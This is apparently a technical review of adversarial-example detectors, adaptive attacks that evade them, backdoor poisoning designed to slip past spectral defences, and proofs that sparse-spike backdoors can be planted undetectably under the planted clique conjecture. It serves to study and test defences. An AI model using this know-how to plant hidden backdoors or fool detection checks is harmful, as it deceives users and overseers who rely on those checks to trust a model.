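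The clearest test with an informed attacker involves a defence that removes perturbations instead of detecting them. It keeps only the largest frequency coefficients of an image before classifying it, and its developers claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker changes 55 pixels. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the filter and the network together and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

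Carlini and Wagner had found the same for a 3 × 3 blur. It corrected 80% of attacks that only just fooled the network, but an attacker who knew about the blur didn't need to change the image any more than before. This test doesn't settle whether an attacker could evade the high-frequency sieve described earlier, because that would require fooling the network both with and without the filter.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

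Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, a detector that withstands perturbations up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands perturbations up to half that size.

The theorem concerns a system that either names a class or rejects the input. Such a system is robust at distance ε for a clean input if it classifies that input correctly and, for every change of length up to ε, either still names the right class or rejects. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that doesn't need to reject anything:

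1. Run the system on the input z, which may be an attacked version of a clean input x. If the system names a class, give that answer.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one it accepts, and answer with the class it gives that input.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. If z is within ε/2 of x, the search always finds an accepted input, because x itself is in range and the system accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 from z, so it is at most ε from x. The system correctly classifies every input it accepts within ε of x, so the answer is correct.

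Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

The new classifier is impractical because it must search a region with thousands of dimensions for every rejected input. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited mainly by data, not computation. A surprising claim about detection at distance ε therefore deserves as much doubt as the same claim about classification at ε/2.

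He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best ones known at the time. The published results for the Mahalanobis detector implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 when each colour value can change by 20/255. By the theorem, some classifier would then reach 81% at 10/255, but the best real one, trained without extra data, reached 59%. The results for Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implied at least 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, compared with 30% for the best classifier.

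The comparison implies that either the detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or the attacks used to test them were too weak. This doesn't prove that the claims were false, but the second explanation is more likely because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks.

Conversely, the theorem implies that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, although the detector may reject more clean inputs. Certified defences fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier Tramèr considered had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and a practical certified detector had 37% at 8/255. Allowing a defence to reject inputs therefore seems to roughly double the distance at which it can certify similar accuracy.

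The argument works only with a true distance, in which two steps of ε/2 never lead farther than ε. The usual measure of a patch's size doesn't have this property, so the theorem doesn't apply to defences like ODDR. Readers also can't use the theorem to check a paper that reports only an AUROC, because an AUROC averages over all thresholds.

### Poisoned examples that blend in

Defences against poisoned training data have a similar weakness. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both assume that a network gives poisoned examples noticeably different activations from clean ones. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks designed to avoid this separation, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. In both, the attacker controls a small part of the training data but not the training itself.

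The table compares them with six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images labelled as the attacker's class. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| | Six earlier attacks | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 89.0–99.9 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Poison removed by spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Attack success afterwards | 1.1–96.4 | 62.0 | 93.1 |
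| Poison removed by SPECTRE | 96.4–100 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Attack success afterwards | 0.8–7.7 | 69.0 | 94.8 |

Spectral signatures also removed 4.5% of the clean images, so against the two new attacks it did only two to three times better than removing images at random. SPECTRE's result of exactly 0% is worse than random removal from the right class would give, so it may have selected the wrong class to clean. That never happened with the successful attacks in Hayase and colleagues' tests, but none of those attacks was designed to evade SPECTRE.

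The attacker's advantage shrinks as the number of poisoned images grows. When Qi and colleagues increased it from 150 to 1,000, the attacks became much easier to detect. They attribute this to the network learning a stronger signal for a more common trigger. Adding poisoned images also reduces the shift needed for detection. For a class with 5,000 clean images, 64 features and uniform noise of standard deviation σ, 150 poisoned images must have a common shift of about 2.0σ for an eigenvalue to leave the bulk. With 1,000 poisoned images, a shift of about 0.9σ is enough.

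Concealment also makes the attack less effective. As Qi and colleagues increased the concealment in Adaptive-Blend, the share of poison that SPECTRE removed fell from 67% to 0%, but attack success without any defence fell from 89% to 57%. An intermediate level of concealment, at which the attack still succeeded 74% of the time, was already enough to stop SPECTRE from removing any poison.

Using fewer poisoned images is not enough to hide an ordinary attack. SPECTRE removed 84% of the poisoned images in one of the earlier attacks, even when there were only 50 of them.

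### Secrecy, randomness and several detectors

Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped very little in Carlini and Wagner's tests. In one, the attacker trained a copy of the defended network on different data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the original 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed when neither network had a defence. Borji found that images designed to evade one Mahalanobis detector evaded another, fitted on separate data, equally well. This undermines the earlier argument that the attacker would need the exact means and covariance.

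Hiding that a detector exists at all is more useful. In Borji's experiments, the Mahalanobis detector caught 98% of PGD attacks that did not account for it. But this protection works only if attackers never suspect a detector, and this kind of defence is well known.

Randomness gave better results in 2017. One detector switched off random neurons, repeated the classification and flagged images whose answers varied. An attacker who knew about the detector had to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time with changes people couldn't see, but Carlini and Wagner considered the detector the most promising of the ten.

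ME-Net, a later defence, resembles a randomised spectral filter. It deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image from its larger singular values. Tramèr and colleagues measured 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the kind of attack its developers had used. An attack that accounted for the random deletions reduced accuracy to 15%, and to 13% for a version of ME-Net that rebuilt the image differently. They also found that the singular value step barely changed the image after the deletions, so most of the remaining robustness probably came from training on damaged images.

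*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes detecting attacks on medical images by adding random noise, and argues that evading this detector is as hard as making an attack that still works after noise is added. The earlier results suggest that such attacks often exist, though they may need larger changes to the image.

A secret random projection of the activations cannot distinguish an attacked image from a clean image with the same activation, because all projections of the two activations are identical. Neither can any other statistic computed from the activations. Tramèr and colleagues came close enough to such a match to fool one CIFAR-10 classifier and its detector every time. A random projection could help only against attacks that disturb the activations and depend on knowing which directions the defender checks.

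Random defences also give a persistent attacker several chances. If a defence makes a fresh random choice for each attempt and independently catches an attacked image 90% of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting the image through at least once.

Combining detectors adds constraints for the attacker, but it also adds false alarms. Together, five detectors that each have a 1% false alarm rate can flag up to 5% of clean inputs. Li and Li's chain was an extreme case of this. In Borji's study, an attack aimed at two layers together evaded every Mahalanobis variant he tested. Tramèr and colleagues likewise reduced the accuracy of a group of networks from a reported 57% to less than 5%, although the networks had been trained on different tasks to make them fail differently.

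The attacks were less successful against a defence with one detector per class, each trained on attacked images. At a 5% false alarm rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for the other. Adversarial training alone did better than 37%, so the remaining protection may come more from the training than from the number of detectors.

### What a fair test requires

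An adaptive attack has to target everything the defender uses: the network, the detector, any filtering and any randomness. Including one in the evaluation isn't enough. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with an adaptive attack, and found all thirteen weaker than claimed. ME-Net's evaluation included two adaptive attacks that did worse than its standard attack. An informed attacker can always use the standard attack instead, so this result was a sign that the adaptive attacks were poor.

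Another useful check is to allow very large changes. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1 and can change by 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier gives that square a single answer, which is right for about 10% of images when there are ten equally common classes. For the group of networks, the developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at this distance, which shows that their attack was missing successful changes. They instead took the decline in accuracy as evidence of real robustness.

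Results also need a fixed false alarm rate, and Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a false alarm rate of 1%. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) count an attack as successful only if the network gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer and the detector, set to a stated false alarm rate, doesn't flag the image. They tested four previously unbroken detectors and reduced them all to an AUROC below 0.5. One detector's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. With changes to the images of the same size, Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded every time at a 5% false alarm rate, and 93% of the time even when the detector flagged half of all clean images.

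The defender must set the threshold on clean data that was not used to fit the detector. In Borji's tests, a Mahalanobis detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to resist the informed attack, but its threshold came from the data used to fit it, and its real false alarm rate was 77% instead of the intended 5%. The resistance disappeared when the threshold was set properly.

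A test of a defence against poisoned data should let the attacker redesign the poisoned examples with the defence in mind, and it should cover a range of poisoning levels. Qi and colleagues' attacks would look much less effective if they had tested them only with 1,000 poisoned images, and SPECTRE would look nearly perfect if they had tested it only against the six earlier attacks.

Even a careful test gives only an upper bound on a defence's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues stopped attacking the per-class detectors when doubling the steps and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. A better attack might lower it further, and only a certificate could rule that out.

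## Are there backdoors that no efficient spectral test can find?

An attack that evades every published detector may still fail against the next one. A much stronger attack would evade every efficient test, including ones not yet invented. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that such backdoors exist in one simple type of network if a well-known conjecture is true. The backdoor is hidden in a weak spike along a direction with only a few non-zero entries.

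### Three limits for a sparse spike

Suppose a defender has t vectors with d coordinates each, such as activations or the weight vectors of t neurons. The vectors are either pure noise with variance 1 in every direction, or noise with extra variance θ along an unknown direction with only k non-zero entries. Deciding between the two is the detection problem of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).

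How strong the spike has to be depends on the test. The table ignores constant factors.

| Test | Weakest detectable spike | With d = t = 10,000 and k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Any test, with unlimited computing time | √(k·log d/t) | 0.14 |
| Known fast tests for sparse directions | k·√(log d/t) | 0.61 |
| Top eigenvalue | √(d/t) | 1 |

The last row is the ordinary detection threshold, which ignores sparsity.

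A test with unlimited time can try every set of k coordinates and find the direction with the most variance in each. Along any one direction, noise changes the sample variance by about √(2/t), or 0.014 here. Searching more directions turns up larger deviations by chance, but the largest grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of directions searched. That logarithm is at most about k·log d, which gives the first limit. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 coordinates out of 10,000, so the search would take about 10⁴⁵ years at a billion sets per second.

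A fast alternative measures the variance of each coordinate separately. If the spike's 20 non-zero entries are equal in size, each of those coordinates gets a twentieth of the extra variance. This increase has to exceed the largest chance fluctuation among 10,000 coordinates, which is of order √(log d/t), so θ has to be about k times that fluctuation. This estimate omits constants that matter at this size. With a 1% false alarm rate, θ has to reach about 0.83 for the test to catch the spike half the time. That is still better than the top eigenvalue, but the advantage disappears once k exceeds roughly √(d/log d), which is 33 in this example.

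Between the first two limits, detection is possible in principle, but nobody knows a fast way to do it. A spike of strength 0.3, which is in this range, doesn't show in the top eigenvalue. Anyone who knew its direction could detect it at about 21 standard errors, so an attacker can use the direction as a secret key.

### The planted clique conjecture

The lack of a known fast method doesn't prove that none exists. The main evidence comes from another problem, called planted clique.

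Among N people, a coin flip for each pair decides whether they know each other. Someone may then have picked q people at random and introduced them all to each other, making them a clique, which is a group in which everyone knows everyone else. The task is to tell whether this happened.

If q is larger than any clique that arises by chance, exhaustive search will reveal the planted one. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* gives this limit as 2·log₂ N, and the conjectured limit for polynomial-time algorithms as √N. For N = 10,000 these are 27 and 100. (The first formula is accurate only for enormous N. At this size the largest chance clique almost always has 21 members.)

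The spectral test for cliques has a threshold much like the one for spikes. The test represents the network as a matrix with +1 for each pair who know each other and −1 for each pair who don't. The noise eigenvalues reach about 2√N, and the planted clique adds a block of ones whose eigenvalue is q. The largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix reveals the clique only when q exceeds about √N.

Better algorithms can find cliques somewhat smaller than this. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, find cliques larger than 0.332·√N in about N^2.37 time. Algorithms can also find cliques at smaller multiples of √N, but each halving of the clique size multiplies the running time by roughly N. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm works when q is at most N^(1/2−ε), for any fixed ε above zero.

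Kunisky and Mao describe decades of failed attempts to do better, and proofs that several broad families of algorithms can't succeed. These families include certain random searches, tests based on low-degree polynomials, and a powerful type of convex optimisation, although the proof for convex optimisation doesn't quite cover every clique size below √N. Some cryptographers trust the conjecture enough to build on it. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2025) designed a public-key encryption scheme whose security depends on a stronger form of the conjecture and one other assumption.

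A planted clique, which is a block of extra links among a few people, resembles a sparse spike, which is a block of extra covariance among a few coordinates. Berthet and Rigollet used this resemblance in 2013 to quickly convert a network into a set of data vectors. A fast test for weak sparse spikes would therefore also detect cliques that are conjectured to be undetectable by any fast test. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) credits Brennan and Bresler with showing that this conjecture implies the spikes are hard to detect in Gaussian weights, the case that matters for backdoors.

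The reduction works in only one direction, so refuting the planted clique conjecture would remove the main evidence that sparse PCA is hard but would not automatically give defenders a fast test for sparse spikes.

### Complexity theory in 2026

AI systems overturned several hardness conjectures in 2026, but nobody appears to have proved or refuted this one by early December. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP there would be a fast way to find the largest clique in any network. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. A refutation would be easier, since it needs only one fast algorithm. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026), from October, still relies on a conjecture to rule out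 all polynomial-time tests for planted cliques.

Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a way to multiply n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps among the solutions to 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October. Kunisky and Mao's algorithm for finding cliques above 0.332·√N takes about as long as a matrix multiplication, so the new method cuts its running time from about N^2.37 to N^2.25 but doesn't let it find smaller cliques.

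OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October. ETH held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be true, needs at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c above zero. The refutation sounds like the most threatening result, but it doesn't settle the planted clique conjecture, for two reasons.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns the hardest formulas, while the planted clique conjecture concerns typical random graphs, so an algorithm for one problem doesn't automatically give an algorithm for the other.

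The other reason is speed. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))).

With a million variables, log log n/√(log n) is about 0.71, so even if the hidden constant is 1, the exponent falls by less than a third. The planted clique conjecture rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, which are far faster than that. Planted clique already had algorithms that beat exponential time. For N = 10,000, checking every group of 27 people means checking about 10⁸⁰ groups, which is impossible in practice but tiny compared with 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010.

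Fortnow adds in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false. Some of those consequences, about the time needed to find cliques in worst-case networks, now need other support. Kunisky and Mao's evidence for the planted clique conjecture doesn't depend on ETH.

Still, this year's refutations of other hardness hypotheses are a reason for caution. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lists four central ones, including ETH and the hyperclique hypothesis, that were refuted within weeks with the help of AI, each by an algebraic algorithm. Much of the evidence for the planted clique conjecture consists of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail, and a new algorithm might fall outside those families.

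### What the 2022 theorem covers

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a client who hires a trainer for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, whose weights are random. An honest trainer draws each neuron's weight vector from pure Gaussian noise, while a malicious one draws it from noise with a weak spike in a secret sparse direction. The rest of the training is honest and uses the client's data.

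Anyone who knows the direction can change the network's output by altering the input slightly. Without the direction, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the compromised network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The theorem assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which follows from the planted clique conjecture.

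This result applies to every efficient spectral test, whichever matrix the test examines. Goldwasser and colleagues say that spectral signatures and SPECTRE would have to solve planted clique to detect the backdoor. Both methods look for poisoned training examples, but this backdoor uses none. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would be detectable, citing the success of spectral signatures.

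The theorem covers only networks whose hidden weights are random and stay random, unlike those of any network in practical use. It also describes what happens as the network grows, without specifying how large the network must be. A test's advantage is the share of compromised networks it flags minus the share of honest ones. The theorem shows that this advantage tends to zero, but Eggen and colleagues point out that it need not shrink as fast as cryptographers normally require. At a given size, a test that flags 7% of compromised networks and 5% of honest ones would not contradict the theorem.

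Two other constructions in the 2022 paper don't depend on planted clique. One hides a backdoor in a different model with random features, and its security depends on the worst-case hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other uses digital signatures and works for any classifier, but it is hidden only from people who can query the model but can't see inside it. Eggen and colleagues note that anyone who inspects the weights can easily find the part that checks the signature.

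Goldwasser and colleagues also conclude that an undetectable backdoor could hide a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produced robust classifiers, and an attacker could plant such a backdoor in them. The compromised classifier would pass every efficient test of robustness, although every input would have an adversarial example.

Networks with Lipschitz certificates avoid this problem if the certified radius is larger than the changes the backdoor needs. An input can't have a valid certificate if the backdoor can flip its classification within that radius, so a compromised network would have far fewer certified inputs than one without a backdoor. Computing the certificates is efficient and would reveal this difference.

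### Two extensions to trained image classifiers

In papers from May 2026, two groups try to bring these results closer to practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues present a backdoor for already trained image classifiers and prove that detecting it, in a particular sense, is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Eggen and colleagues present a backdoor that uses directions a trained classifier has already learned, and they conjecture that detecting it is intractable in practice.

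To prove that a backdoor is undetectable, one needs a description of what clean weights look like, which is available for random networks but not for trained ones. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the compromised model with a copy of the clean model that has random noise added to its weights, and prove that no efficient test can reliably tell the two apart. They don't prove that the compromised model looks like the original clean model, or like anything an honest developer would publish.

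They defend this choice by arguing that a good detector should accept the noisy copy, because the copy gives the same answers as the original under a mild condition. That is a fair requirement for a detector that must never reject a harmless model, but a website that hosts models could be stricter. If honest developers rarely add noise to finished weights, the site could reject every model that shows signs of it and lose few honest uploads. The theorem doesn't rule out a test for the noise itself. Eggen and colleagues similarly criticise the comparison because the noisy copy isn't a naturally occurring set of weights.

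(The paper also states its hardness assumption too broadly. It allows k to be as large as √d and treats any spike far below k·√(log d/t) as undetectable. With t = d and k = √d, this limit is √(log d), which grows without bound, so a spike of strength 2 eventually counts as undetectable. But its top sample eigenvalue is 4.5, clearly outside the bulk edge of 4. The assumption is plausible only when k is well below √d.)

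Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial comparison but have no proof. They reduce the question to telling apart two unknown distributions of trained weights, and conjecture that nobody can do this in practice. Researchers haven't spent decades trying and failing to solve this problem, as they have with planted clique. The conjecture has some intuitive appeal, because a spectral test would have to distinguish the backdoor from the network's many learned features, which also produce outliers.

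The experiments provide little evidence about spectral tests because neither set included a spectral detector. Choudhary and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which all try to reconstruct the trigger. The average advantage over nine combinations of network and data set was 0.12, equivalent to flagging 32% of compromised models and 20% of clean ones. Eggen and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and a second method that reconstructs triggers, along with three ways of altering the weights. The 2022 theorem makes it unlikely that an efficient spectral test would succeed on the random networks the theorem covers, but the question is open for trained classifiers.

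Choudhary and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. A buyer who knew how accurate such a classifier should be might notice the larger drops.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues discussed several ways to do this.

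The malicious trainer in this attack tampers only with the random numbers, so the client can supply them and require a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Alternatively, several servers can generate the numbers together, which works as long as at least one of them is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach suits a client who is only renting computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the trainer also contributes expertise, and it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model.

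Another option is to add random noise to each input before classifying it, as in randomised smoothing. This can mask the small change that activates the backdoor, but the user has to know roughly how large that change is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to need a larger change. If the change is large enough, the noise needed to mask it would make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

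In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved that a user can remove backdoors without detecting them if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The user doesn't need to see the weights.

For example, a model might be meant to compute a linear function with no constant term. To get the answer for an input x, the user picks a random vector r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. If r varies widely enough, both queries look like random inputs, even when x contains a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the subtraction therefore gives a wrong result at most about 2% of the time. Nobody knows a comparable rule for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat, so the method doesn't yet apply to ordinary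 image classifiers.

Users of such models can instead try fine-tuning on clean data, but results are mixed. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive further training by gradient descent, but left open whether those hidden in random weights can. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some configurations but not consistently, and consider it unreliable on its own. Eggen and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which deletes weights that are inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. None of the defences they tested, including this one, removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. Luong and Chen's results for language models were also mixed.

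The user also has no way to check whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor. If no efficient test could detect it before fine-tuning, a clean result afterwards doesn't show that it is gone.
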